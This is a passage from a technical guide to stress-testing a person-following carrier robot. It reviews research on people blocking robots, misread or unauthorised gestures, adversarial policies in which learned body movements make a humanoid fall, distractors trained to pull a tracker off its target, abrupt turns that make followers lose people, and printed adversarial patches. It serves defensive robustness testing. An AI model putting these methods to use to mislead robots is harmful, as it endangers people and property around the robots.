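None of these trials asked people to keep the robot from its goal for as long as they could, which is what the bored visitor in the threat model wants to do. Testers will have to measure the effect of this behavior themselves.

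### The freezing problem

A robot can freeze because its predictions of where people will go are too uncertain. Suppose the uncertainty in the carrier's prediction of a person's sideways position grows by 30 cm for every second it predicts ahead. Half a second ahead, the uncertainty equals the 15 cm the carrier has to spare in the corridor, and the prediction no longer guarantees room to pass. The carrier then stops for someone who may have been about to step aside.

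Planning for people's reactions can help a robot get past people in its way. In simulation, SICNav moved slowly towards people who were blocking a doorway, and they let it through. A version that assumed people would keep a constant velocity went back and forth in front of them. But the simulation's rules made those pedestrians give way, which someone who wants to block a robot will not do.

Anyone can block a robot that always yields, even if it predicts people's movements well. In the two-metre corridor, a visitor can do this by standing in the middle, because the carrier cannot get past without a near miss. In a somewhat wider corridor, the visitor can take one step sideways to close whichever gap the carrier chooses. More training cannot solve this unless the robot accepts a greater risk of contact. Fan and colleagues observed the same trade-off in a dense simulated crowd, where an emergency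 rule greatly reduced collisions but left robots stuck slightly more often.

The robot can also ask the person to move. In *Towards Path-Creative Navigation* (2026), a real robot stopped at a safe distance from a pedestrian blocking its way, asked them aloud to clear the passage and waited until it was free. It completed the task in seven of ten trials, while two comparison methods failed every time, a statistically significant difference (p about 0.003). However, the method only works if the person is willing to move. People do block delivery robots for fun, and a visitor who does this to the carrier may stay to hear it ask again.

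A determined person can always stop the carrier, so the tester should measure what it does while blocked and how quickly it recovers. A volunteer could stand in its way for ten seconds once a minute, stepping aside when a timer sounds. The tester would record any contact, how far the carrier reversed, whether it asked for help and how long it took to move again. If the carrier sets off at once, it loses ten seconds a minute, or 17% of its working time. If it needs another 20 seconds to find its route again, it loses half.

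## Testing with gestures and body movements

Some robots let a person stop, start or redirect them by moving an arm. Suppose the carrier has a camera, stops when someone raises a palm and follows when someone beckons. It may mistake an unrelated movement, such as a wave to a friend, for a command, miss a real command, or obey someone who has no authority to give one. A robot that reacts to every moving hand will miss few commands but make many false starts and stops, so a tester has to measure the three failures separately.

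### A carrier switched on and off by gestures

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, counted unwanted commands on a real carrier robot with a camera and a laser scanner. A neural network, fine-tuned on 1,825 images, sorted each camera picture into one of three categories: a gesture to switch the robot on, a gesture to switch it off, or neither. Once on, the robot kept facing its operator from about a metre away. (A second network, which used only the laser scanner, did the steering. A later section covers it.)

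The researchers tested whether the gesture network would be safer after adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause the largest error within a set limit. The brightness of each colour in each pixel could change by at most one or two steps on a 256-step scale. People cannot see such a change, but a two-step change could make the network classify a switch-off gesture as a switch-on gesture. The researchers then ran the robot with each version of the network in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight, artificial light and an operator in a surgical mask.

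| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Unwanted mode changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.4% | 2 |
| Adversarial, one step | 92.8% | 2 |
| Adversarial, two steps | 71.9% | 18 |

The 18 errors were spread across all seven scenarios. Seven of the errors occurred in the two scenarios where the robot was supposed to stay idle.

Lechner and colleagues counted an error only if it changed the robot's mode. If the network wrongly detects a switch-on gesture while the robot is already on, nothing happens. The share of misread images can therefore be a poor guide to what the robot does. Mild adversarial training more than quadrupled that share, from 1.6% to 7.2%, yet the number of unwanted mode changes stayed at two. With counts this small, the true rates of unwanted mode changes could still differ a lot, but these are at least errors an operator would notice.

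The error count leaves out missed commands, so a robot that ignored every gesture would get a perfect score of zero. Because the count also depends on the robot's mode, a tester should try each meaningless movement both while the robot is waiting and while it is following. The 18 errors cannot be converted into a rate per hour because Lechner and colleagues do not say how long the scenarios lasted.

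Their network judged each picture separately. A more recent robot, in *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair* (2026), starts following a person when they gesture, locks on to them, and stops when they hold both hands near their shoulders for a set time. Requiring a held pose filters out brief misreadings, but it can also cause the robot to miss real commands.

### Fewer false commands, more missed ones

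Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Underwater Diver-Robot Interaction*, measured this trade-off with a real underwater robot that recognises seven hand gestures. In 93 trials, people made a "hold" gesture followed by a task gesture, such as "dive". The researchers recorded what the network recognised and replayed the recordings under different rules.

| Rule | Commands missed | Intervals between tasks with a false command |
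|---|---|---|
| Act on every task gesture | 12 of 93 | 32 of 91 |
| Act only within 5 s after "hold" | 28 of 93 | 7 of 91 |
| Same, but "surface" must last 0.3 s | 21 of 93 | Not reported |

The "hold" rule prevented most false commands but more than doubled the missed ones. In nine of the 16 extra misses, the network briefly detected "surface" (a raised thumb) while the hand was still moving from "hold" to the intended gesture, and this used up the permission. Requiring "surface" to last 0.3 s removed all nine errors, but it delayed real "surface" commands by 0.39 s on average and rejected two that were too short. Raising the requirement to 0.4 s blocked more real commands without reducing false ones.

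The carrier would travel another 39 cm during such a delay, so it should obey the stop gesture at once, even if this causes some needless stops. It can wait for confirmation before obeying the follow gesture. Similarly, "hold" needs no earlier permission on the underwater robot.

One gesture, for surfacing and taking off, needs both thumbs. In seven of nine attempts the network first classified it as plain "surface", in some cases because the person had raised one thumb before the other. Photographs of finished gestures would not have revealed this problem with in-between poses, so a test should use the whole movement, from arms at rest to arms at rest.

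### Commands from the wrong person

A typical gesture recogniser accepts any hand in view. In *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026) made a small indoor drone obey gestures only while it recognises an enrolled operator's face. But the software does not check that the hand and face belong to the same person, so a bystander's gesture can be accepted while the operator is in view. A test with a stranger alone in front of the camera would not reveal this weakness.

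The check also causes missed commands. It wrongly rejected the operator 0.32% of the time on still images, but in 19.3% of frames in flight. Part of the increase came from the drone's poorer video, and part from a stricter threshold that Salih and colleagues chose to keep strangers out. With the original threshold, the in-flight rate was 7.3%.

Who can control the carrier should depend on the command. Anyone about to be hit must be able to stop it, but only the assigned person should be able to make it follow. The drawback is that the bored visitor in the threat model can bring it to a standstill by raising a palm, without blocking the corridor.

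Cars on public roads have to obey police officers they have never seen, so operators cannot be enrolled in advance. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes automated vehicles that drove through emergency scenes or failed to comply with police gestures. Some commercial robotaxis now respond to traffic police, but how a vehicle should act when someone's authority is uncertain remains an open problem.

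### A script for each failure

| Failure | What the volunteers do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless movement taken for a command | One person waves to a colleague, adjusts a hat, scratches their head and lifts a phone, once while the carrier waits and once while it follows | Any change of mode |
| Real command missed | The assigned person raises a palm while the carrier drives at full speed, then beckons after it has stopped | The carrier is still moving 1.5 s after the palm is up, or has not started to follow within 3 s of the beckoning |
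| Command obeyed without authority | A stranger beckons while alone, then beside the assigned person, whose hands stay still, then while the assigned person signals "stop" | The carrier follows the stranger or starts to move |

The carrier needs 0.3 s to react and 0.67 s to brake, so the 1.5 s limit leaves about half a second for recognising the gesture. The stop test must start with a moving robot. *OpenZilo* (2026), which tests robot control with a sensor ring worn on the finger, counts a stop command as successful only if a moving robot verifiably comes to rest. Its success rates also account for failures of communication and movement, which a test of the recogniser alone would miss.

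Each volunteer should make every gesture at three speeds (taking 0.5, 1 and 2 s) in each of three kinds of light (bright, dim and with a window behind them). With 12 volunteers, that is 108 runs per gesture. If no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.7% when all runs are independent, but 22% when the tester cautiously counts each volunteer as one run.

There is some evidence that all three factors matter:

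- **Light.** In *Towards Senior-Robot Interaction* (2025), a robot dog's software recognised 24 of 25 hand gestures in bright light and 21 of 25 in dim light. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.35, so a tester would need more than 25 gestures in each light to confirm the effect.
- **Speed.** In *Enhancing Hand Palm Motion Gesture Recognition by Eliminating Reference Frame Bias* (2025), a robot arm stopped when its user made a "go down" gesture, probably too quickly. That system defaults to stopping when a gesture is unclear. The opposite mistake would be far more dangerous on the carrier, so the log should record which command the software recognised as well as whether it was wrong.
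- **People and recording conditions.** The classifier of Salih and colleagues identified 99.7% of images correctly when the training and test images came from the same recording session, 91.0% on average when they came from different sessions, and 78.3% through the camera of the drone on the ground. The same person made the gestures in all the recording sessions, so results with strangers would probably be worse.

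Existing datasets offer little variety in people. *FR-GESTURE* (2026) contains 3,312 samples of 12 commands for ground robots, recorded indoors and outdoors at distances of 1 to 7 m, but only seven people performed them.

### How well software reads pedestrians' gestures

Passers-by have not learned the gestures a robot is designed to recognize, and they use their own. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether software can interpret these gestures, mostly using recordings. The results therefore show what a single component can do, not how a whole robot would behave.

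In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) gave three vision-language models short clips of one actor making traffic gestures. The models' F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, ranged from 0.14 to 0.39. Descriptions written by licensed drivers scored only 0.70, perhaps because each clip lasted about a quarter of a second. One model answered "stop" for 56 of 62 clips and "hail" for the other six. Because this model would score very well on a test that contained only stop gestures, there is good reason to include other movements.

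Real street gestures are harder to see than acted ones. Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, searched 346 street videos and found only 23 in which someone clearly gestured to the car. GPT-4o missed the gesture or was unsure in 21 of them. Sixteen of these gestures were small or quick, such as a hand raised near the waist. The model was also wrong or unsure about 26 of 46 videos without gestures. In four of these, people were moving their arms for unrelated reasons, such as holding a phone or adjusting a hat. In most of the rest, they were looking at the car or crossing the road.

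Models can also recognise a gesture but choose the wrong response to it. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) paired the same photographs of six gestures with eight descriptions of the setting, such as a crane site, a hospital ward or a living room. GPT-4o named the gesture correctly in 98.4% of cases but chose the right response in only 53.3%. A rule that ignored the photograph and always gave the most common answer for the setting would have scored 58.3%. Telling the models the name of the gesture raised their scores by at most 3.2 points, so recognition was not the main problem.

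The models also made different mistakes. GPT-4o failed to call for necessary action in 20.4% of cases and called for needless action in 2.9%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 1.9% and 33.1%. Four of the five models almost never answered that the situation was unclear, although this was the right answer a quarter of the time. A small group judged which answers were correct, and Kim and colleagues did not test how often other people would agree with that group.

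The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But a robot with a strong general model will not necessarily respond to gestures. *GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that current vision-language-action models for robot arms take their instructions from text and do not use gestures, so a robot steered by such a model could miss signals such as a raised palm.

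Other systems first estimate the positions of a person's joints, then classify their movement. Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, used 180 videos of pedestrians in four classes: "stop", "go", "thank or greet" and no gesture. Their classifier was right 87% of the time overall but recognised only 71% of the "stop" gestures, mistaking the rest for "go" or "thank or greet". Adding the speed of the hands to their position had raised its recognition of "stop" gestures from 59% to 71%. Judging from the percentages, the test set probably had 54 videos, 17 of them "stop" gestures, so the improvement amounts to two videos.

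Formal police signals are easier to recognize because officers make them in a standard way. *RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) reports 93.3% accuracy on videos of Chinese traffic police, where always giving the most common answer would score 56.6%. Training adds a penalty for reading "stop" as a command to move, and the system gives no command when its confidence is low. It gives the first correct command an average of 0.15 s after a gesture begins, not counting the time to find the officer's joints or the car's response time.

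### Body movements that defeat a policy

Movements that don't resemble any command can also make a policy fail. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed this in games between simulated humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of a blocker, and an ordinary blocker beat it in 47% of games.

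The researchers then kept the runner's policy fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a new blocker against it. The training rewarded only winning and gave the blocker no access to the runner's network. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner. The new blocker won 86% of games without standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

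To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical one. This "blind" runner won 99% of games against the new blocker, but lost 78% against an ordinary one, which was worse than before. So observing the blocker's body had caused the runner's falls. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough.

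Training the runner further against the new blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found another blocker that won at least as often as the first. Unlike the first, this one won through contact, by tripping the runner.

These experiments differ greatly from an encounter with a robot in a corridor. The runner received the exact positions of its opponent's joints, while the carrier has only camera images and distance readings. A humanoid can fall after one bad step, but a carrier on four wheels is much more stable. The attacker also needed 20 million steps of practice, which would take more than 11 days without a break at the carrier's 20 decisions a second. A person would then have to reproduce the movements accurately. Gleave and colleagues did not test a physical robot or a human attacker.

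The result still limits what a tester can conclude from live trials. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Gleave notes that such weaknesses would be hard to find by hand, because the opponents that exploit them do not look challenging to people. If 20 volunteers wave their arms at the carrier and nothing happens, a harmful movement may still exist, and a search in simulation would be more likely to find it.

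### Deliberately misleading gestures

Very few tests use gestures meant to mislead a robot, and there seems to be no published trial of this kind on a real navigation robot. The studies of pedestrians' gestures above used ordinary or acted gestures. Published attacks on vision-language-action models mostly use printed patches, altered images or text.

Testers will therefore have to develop their own tests. Volunteers could start with movements that fall between two commands, since these confused the underwater robot: raising a palm and then switching to a beckoning motion, beckoning with the palm held up, or stopping a gesture halfway. Two people could also make opposite gestures at the same time.

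Each of these runs needs a comparison run in which the volunteer walks the same line at the same speed with their arms at their sides. Without it, a carrier that stops because someone is close could appear to be responding to a gesture.

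## Testing person-following robots with distractors and lost targets

The carrier's usual job is to follow one person, a task researchers call embodied visual tracking. It has to find that person in every camera image, stay a metre or more behind, and keep going when other people get in the way. Someone crossing in front of the camera can hide the person for a moment, and someone walking between the person and the carrier can hide them for much longer. The carrier can also follow the wrong person if the two look similar enough.

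Mistakes are more serious here than in software that finds people in recorded video, because the robot aims its own camera. If the carrier starts following a stranger, its camera turns away from the right person, who may never come back into view.

### A game in which the distractors learn

An early test of this problem took the form of a game. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Distraction-Robust Active Visual Tracking*, simulated a tracker that has to follow a target, while the target and several distractors work as a team to make it fail. The rewards depend on how far each player is from the spot where the tracker wants the target to be:

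d = |ρ − ρ*| / ρ_max + |θ − θ*| / θ_max

Here ρ is the player's distance from the tracker, θ is its angle from the tracker's heading, and ρ* and θ* mark the desired spot. The other two values set the scale. At every step the players earn:

- Tracker: 1 − d(target)
- Target: d(target) − 1
- Each distractor: d(target) − 1 − d(distractor)

A distractor therefore scores best when it stands where the target should be while the target gets away. Any player that collides loses a point. Without this penalty, the distractors tended to surround and block the tracker, which is effective but does not test whether the tracker can recognize its target.

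The players first train against each other in the game by reinforcement learning, using exact positions instead of images. The researchers save the opponents' policies every 50,000 steps, which gives them a collection of opponents ranging from clumsy to skilled. A second tracker, which uses only camera images, then plays against opponents from this collection and learns to copy what the first tracker would have done.

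Zhong and colleagues scored each tracker over 100 episodes. An episode counted as a success only if the tracker followed the target to the end, and it stopped early if the tracker lost the target for five seconds in a row. With four distractors walking between random points, the new tracker succeeded in 54 episodes, and a version that had practised only against such random walkers succeeded in 53. With two distractors that had learned to mislead, the new tracker succeeded in 44 episodes and the other version in only eight. Testing with random walkers alone would not have shown this difference, although the comparison favours the new tracker because it had practised against distractors that learned to mislead.

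The game also serves as a test of finished trackers. The researchers freeze the tracker and train the target and two distractors against it for another 100,000 steps, which is 83 minutes of play at the carrier's 20 decisions a second. The blocker in the humanoid games needed far more training, but these opponents had already been trained on the game. The rewards of all four trackers fell during the test. The two that combined standard object-tracking software with a simple controller ended with very low scores, although one of them had never lost the target when nobody else was in the room.

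The learned opponents also found a trick that people could copy. The target turns on the spot while the distractors move around it and hide it. Then one distractor walks off, and the tracker follows that distractor. Zhong and colleagues did not try this on a physical robot.

### EVT-Bench and its three splits

Most systems from 2026 report results on EVT-Bench, a set of simulated indoor scenes. The robot receives a description of a person's clothing and has to follow that person. There are three sets of test episodes, called splits, with 1,405 episodes in each:

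- **Single-target:** nobody else is present.
- **Distracted:** other people walk about near the target.
- **Ambiguous:** other people are present, and the description is less specific.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *USS* that the third split differs from the distracted split only in its instruction, which refers to the first person the robot sees. Some systems do better on it than on the distracted split, perhaps because remembering the first person is easier than matching a description.

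*DobotTrack* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the three standard measures. An episode is a success if it ends with the robot facing the target from 1–3 m away. The tracking rate is the share of time steps in which the robot follows properly, and the collision rate is the share of episodes that end because the robot hits the target. Success depends only on how the episode ends, so a robot that follows a stranger for a while and then returns to the right person still succeeds. Under the carrier's rule for following the wrong person, which allows 1 m, that would be a failure.

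### Systems from 2026 on the distracted split

A robot can fail among distractors by picking the wrong person or by driving badly. *ReferTrack* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems. A detector draws a numbered box around every pedestrian in the image. A vision-language-action model then picks one number, or indicates that the target is absent, before it plans a path. The model also keeps a record of the boxes it picked in earlier images.

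This system succeeded in 73.3% of distracted episodes. Success fell to 70.4% without the memory of boxes, and to 55.7% without either the memory or the step that makes the model choose a person before it plans. Most of the benefit therefore comes from that step. When the researchers supplied the target's true box, success rose to 81.5%, and a controller that knew everyone's exact position reached 85.1%. Picking the wrong person therefore lowered success by about 8 points, and the model's driving lowered it by about 4.

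Deng and colleagues reached a similar result with a different model. When they trained it only to reproduce an expert's paths, it succeeded in 55.9% of distracted episodes. Also training it to mark the target with an outline and a box raised the success rate to 63.7%. Adding a memory of the target's appearance raised it to 69.0%, and adding about ten hours of recordings from a real robot raised it to 72.5%. The collision rate fell from 16.5% to 8.3%. The tracking rate hardly changed (83.6% at first and 83.3% at the end), so that measure alone would not have shown the improvement.

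The table includes three more systems. In *VLX-Go*, Lee, Ying and Zhao (2026) trained a model on general images and text before teaching it to follow people. In *TrackWAM*, Gong, Ying and colleagues (2026) built a smaller network that predicts where the target will be next, and compared it with LightNav-0, a general navigation model.

| System | How it learns whom to follow | Success, distracted split | Collisions |
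|---|---|---|---|
| USS | Description | 49.8% | 9.9% |
| VLX-Go | Description | 58.2% | 10.1% |
| DobotTrack | Description | 72.5% | 8.3% |
| ReferTrack | Description | 73.3% | 7.6% |
| LightNav-0 | Description | 82.6% | 4.6% |
| USS | Box around the target in the first image | 83.6% | 2.9% |
| TrackWAM | Box around the target in the first image | 84.3% | 5.2% |

The systems in the last two rows had an easier start. The simulator supplied TrackWAM's box, so the system could not begin with the wrong person. Gong and colleagues tested how well a vision-language model could draw that box from the description. The model failed in 51 of the 1,405 distracted episodes, and TrackWAM had succeeded in 35 of those with the true box. If all 35 became failures, TrackWAM's score would drop by 2.5 points to about 82%, level with LightNav-0. USS used three cameras in both its rows. With one camera and a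 box, it scored 78.1%.

Small differences between systems' scores mean little. When Lee and colleagues evaluated the same model twice, about 23% of the episodes (some 320) changed outcome. If each change is as likely to help as to hurt, two evaluations of an unchanged model will often differ by one or two percentage points. VLX-Go's score rose from 55.8% to 58.2%, or by 34 episodes, after further training on situations the model had got itself into. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

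Lee and colleagues also found a fault in the public test software. It sets up the human figures and the target's identity only for the first episode of each run, so later episodes can show the wrong people. They corrected this for their own tests, but scores from uncorrected software may not be comparable. Published scores for the same model also vary widely. Lee and colleagues list 11.3% for Uni-NaVid on the distracted split, while Ye and colleagues list 31.9%.

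The best systems now score close to a controller that knows every position, which scored 85.1% in Ye and colleagues' tests and 86.7% in Lee and colleagues'. A better controller may exist, but the distracted split leaves little room to separate the top systems.

Gong and colleagues therefore built a harder benchmark, ForkTrack-Bench, in which they control how closely the distractors' clothing matches the target's. They measure the match as the distance between the colours of the two outfits, so other laboratories can reproduce each level of similarity. TrackWAM succeeded in 33.7% of the 300 episodes with distractors, and LightNav-0 in 16.7%. Look-alikes account for only part of the failures, because TrackWAM succeeded in just 49.0% of episodes with nobody but the target present. TrackWAM was also the only system tested that had trained on episodes from this benchmark.

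### When someone keeps blocking the view

A person who crosses in front of the target hides it only briefly. If the carrier follows two metres behind its assigned person, and someone 50 cm wide crosses halfway between them at 1.5 m/s, some part of the assigned person is hidden for only half a second. A memory of recent images can help the carrier keep track of the person during that time. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, removing a memory of 16 images lowered success with a box from 83.6% to 72.2%, while doubling the memory added only half a percentage point.

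A pedestrian who keeps walking between the robot and its target is a much bigger problem. *VP-EVT* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 400 simulated episodes to measure this. In some episodes a pedestrian keeps blocking the robot's view, and in the ordinary ones pedestrians pass without blocking it. OmTrackVLA, the predecessor of VLX-Go, succeeded in 90% of the ordinary episodes and 1% of the blocked ones. In the blocked episodes, its longest loss of the target per episode averaged 19.9 seconds. VLX-Go's memory holds only 32 images, or about three seconds, so after such a gap it would contain no image of the target.

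People steering the robot by remote control succeeded in 92.5% of the blocked episodes, so the task was possible. But Wen and colleagues designed these episodes so that an ordinary follower would lose its target for a long time. The 1% result therefore shows how badly the system copes with a persistent blocker, not how often it would meet one. OmTrackVLA avoided collisions in 97.5% of these episodes.

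Wen and colleagues record target loss separately for targets hidden within the camera's field of view and targets outside it. The distinction helps developers because the robot has to step sideways in the first case and turn in the second. OmTrackVLA spent 13.2 s per blocked episode with its target hidden and 9.1 s with it out of view.

The paper's own system, VP-EVT, starts with the path OmTrackVLA plans and predicts whether following it will keep the view blocked. If so, VP-EVT steers around the blocker. It succeeded in 77.5% of the blocked episodes, and 90.5% of its episodes were collision-free, a lower share than OmTrackVLA's. The only real-world evidence for VP-EVT is a demonstration.

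### Trials on real robots

Gong and colleagues tested four systems on a four-legged robot, using EVT-Bench's definition of success. Each system had 15 trials: five on an indoor route with narrow passages, five on an outdoor walkway and five among other pedestrians.

| System | Simulated distracted split | Indoors | Walkway | Crowd | Real total | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
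| TrackWAM | 84.3% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 12 of 15 | 100 ms |
| MiniCPM-RobotTrack | 53.2% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 8 of 15 | 210 ms |
| OmTrackVLA | 41.5% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 15 | 121 ms |
| LightNav-0 | 82.6% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 15 | 357 ms |

TrackWAM succeeded in 80% of trials, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Its lead over MiniCPM-RobotTrack could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.25), while its larger lead over LightNav-0 is unlikely to be.

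LightNav-0's result is the most striking because it had nearly matched TrackWAM in simulation. Gong and colleagues blame its slow computing, which made it react late to the target's movements. That may be part of the reason, but MiniCPM-RobotTrack was slower than OmTrackVLA and did no worse. LightNav-0's developers also report a complete control cycle of 208–222 ms on the same type of computer, so this installation may have put it at a disadvantage. Either way, a high score on the distracted split did not guarantee that a system would work on another team's robot.

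Camera height also mattered in the crowd trials. In one trial, the target wore a white top and black trousers, and two of the three distractors also wore black trousers. The robot's low camera showed mostly legs. MiniCPM-RobotTrack and LightNav-0 confused the target mainly with those two distractors, while TrackWAM stayed with the right person. Testers should therefore match the distractors' clothing to the target's where the robot's camera can see it, which may not include the jacket.

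Xie and colleagues ran more trials per condition, 320 in all, on a humanoid robot with a chest camera. They had trained the system, USS, only in simulation. They compared four ways of telling it whom to follow at the start: a description, a box around the person, a point on the person, and an outline. A trial failed if the robot switched to another person, or if it turned away and then either lost the target for more than five seconds or never recovered its heading. All other trials counted as successes, so a trial could succeed even if the robot bumped into someone.

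| Scene (20 trials per cell) | Description | Box | Point | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow corridor | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Unrelated pedestrians | 15 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Long route with turns | 14 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Similarly dressed people | 9 | 18 | 16 | 14 |

The differences in the middle two scenes are too small to be meaningful, but among similarly dressed people the robot succeeded twice as often with a box as with a description (p about 0.006). Both candidates wore black tops and only their trousers differed, but the description was enough to tell them apart. The robot either failed to match it to the right person or lost that person afterwards. For the carrier, a staff member could choose the person to follow by tapping them on a screen, but only if that person is already in view.

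### Turning the robot away from its target

Even when nobody is in the way, a robot can lose its target if something turns it, such as a wheel hitting a door sill or a child pulling on the load. Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) studied this in *Knocked Off Course*. They tested three models, Uni-NaVid, LightNav-0 and OmTrackVLA, in 2,102 simulated episodes, 1,405 from EVT-Bench and 697 that they built in other scenes. The models' scores without disturbances suggest that these were single-target episodes.

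Their disturbances move the robot but don't alter its images, so the camera records what really happened and the model could in principle work out how the robot had moved. Every disturbed episode has a clean counterpart, and the researchers report the share of clean success that a disturbance removes.

Three disturbances act throughout the episode. One pushes the robot steadily in a fixed direction, as a slope would. Another turns it slightly with every step forward, as a worn wheel would, and the third pushes it back and forth at random. At the highest severity, each is 48% of a normal step, or about 9 cm for a push and 4° for a turn. The other two disturbances rotate the robot until the target is 10°, 20° or 30° outside the camera's view. One does this abruptly, between one image and the next. The other does it gradually over several images, so the model receives images of the target leaving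 the view.

| Disturbance at highest severity | Uni-NaVid | LightNav-0 | OmTrackVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean success rate) | 61.6% | 91.5% | 78.0% |
| Steady push | −66% | −47% | −59% |
| Steady turning | −54% | −7% | −80% |
| Random pushes | −36% | −19% | −33% |
| Gradual turn away from the target | −69% | −44% | −90% |
| Abrupt turn away from the target | −81% | −91% | −95% |

The abrupt turn was the worst disturbance for every model. A 95% loss would cut OmTrackVLA's success rate from 78% to about 4%. Steady turning hardly affected LightNav-0, which could correct for it while the target was in view, but the model could rarely recover once the target was out of sight. The steady push reduced OmTrackVLA's performance less than Uni-NaVid's, but steady turning reduced it more.

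### Why the models do not turn back

A model might fail to turn back because it never detects the turn, loses the information along the way, or has the information but does not use it. Zlotnikov and colleagues examined the models' internals to find out which.

They began with probes, small models trained to read one fact from a network's internal values. A probe that compared two consecutive images could recover even small movements from the models' early visual processing. Uni-NaVid and OmTrackVLA then shrink each past image to a two-by-two grid to save computing time, which removed at least half of this information. The direction of large turns was still readable at the last stage before the model chooses its action, though in OmTrackVLA only through the turn that the model was already planning.

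Next, the researchers tested whether knowing the target's direction would be enough to find it again. Each time a robot lost the target, a simple controller turned it back, using only movements the model could make. Given the true direction, the controller found the target within 20 steps significantly more often than when it chose a direction at random. After abrupt turns, it restored most of the success lost by LightNav-0 and OmTrackVLA and about half of that lost by Uni-NaVid. Without the controller, all three models made their first turn in the correct direction only slightly more often than chance.

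The last experiment tested whether the models use the direction that the probe can read. The researchers created each turn twice, once to the left and once to the right, with identical images beforehand. They copied part of the internal values from one version into the other and measured how much the model's next turn changed. The share of the effect that this part carries is

M = Σ sign(D)·Δ / Σ |D|

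where D is the change in the model's next turn when the whole event is mirrored, Δ is the change when only the copied part is, and the sums run over all events. Copying everything at the decision stage gave shares of 73–100% in the layers where it worked best. Copying only the direction that the probe reads gave less than 3% in every layer. The parts of the image that contained the target had far more influence. So the models register a large turn but steer mainly by where they see the target, and once it is out of view they have little to go on. The experiment covers only information stored in a simple, linear form, and the models might use the direction in some more complicated way.

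### Teaching one model to recover

Zlotnikov and colleagues then fine-tuned Uni-NaVid on a small set of new examples, equal to 1.7% of its original training data. They made four versions, each adding one change to the one before:

1. Practise on episodes with random turns.
2. Keep the previous image in full detail.
3. Write down which way the robot has turned and on which side the target is, then act.
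4. Penalise the model in training if it makes the same turn after someone swaps "left" and "right" in those statements.

They tested each version on 600 new episodes. They replayed the original model's actions up to the moment the robot lost its target, so every version had to recover from the same position. The success rate rose by 5–8 percentage points after an abrupt turn and by 12–22 after a gradual one, and no version did worse on clean episodes. The fourth version improved the most after gradual turns, from about 30% to about 51%.

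Practice alone accounts for roughly half of that gain, since the first version, which had none of the other changes, gained 11.7 points. The fourth version also improved by 7.8 points on clean episodes, so it had become better at following in general. In the third and fourth versions, the written statements influenced movement, and swapping left and right in them reversed the first turn in 68–84% of cases. But the statements often gave the wrong side for a target that was no longer in view.

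The abrupt turn is still largely unsolved. At the highest severity, Uni-NaVid had lost about 50 percentage points, and the new training recovered 5–8 of them. Performance under the steady push did not improve significantly either. All these results come from simulations of one model, with one training run per version. Zlotnikov and colleagues warn that people could easily cause the abrupt-turn failure on purpose, since it takes only one bump that turns the robot far enough.

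### Scripts for the carrier

A tester can build live trials from these results. If the robot's camera covers 90°, turning the robot 75° puts a person who was in the middle of the image 30° outside the camera's view. The test software can command that turn, so nobody has to push the robot.

| Script | What happens | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | A colleague crosses halfway between the carrier and its assigned person | The carrier follows anyone else for more than 1 m, or loses its person for more than 5 s |
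| Blocking | A colleague walks between them for 20 s, then leaves | The carrier follows the colleague for more than 1 m, or has not found its person 5 s after the view clears |
| Look-alike | A colleague in matching clothes circles the assigned person, who turns on the spot, then walks away | The carrier follows the colleague for more than 1 m |
| Abrupt turn | The assigned person stands still while the software turns the carrier 75° to a random side | The carrier has not found its person within 10 s |

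The look-alike script needs a comparison run in which the colleague makes the same movements in clearly different clothes. Otherwise the tester cannot tell whether the clothing or the movement misled the carrier. In the abrupt-turn script, the tester should also log the direction of the carrier's first turn. A carrier that ignores which way it was turned will still turn the correct way about half the time, so a carrier under test needs at least 15 correct turns out of 20 to show that it does better than chance.

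## Testing with planted patterns, signs and spoken warnings

An adversary can stick a printed pattern on a cupboard, put up a sign or hide a loudspeaker to mislead a robot, then leave before it arrives. The threat model for the bored visitor excludes these attacks, so the tester needs a second one for someone who prepares in advance. The most important part of this second model is what that person knows about the robot, because most published attacks require far more knowledge than a passer-by has.

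### Patterns that hide an object

A network that recognises objects can miss one that has a specially designed print on it, called an adversarial patch. A computer adjusts the print's colours to make the network's error as large as possible. A print adjusted for a single photograph fits only that photograph's arrangement of pixels, and the arrangement changes as soon as the robot moves.

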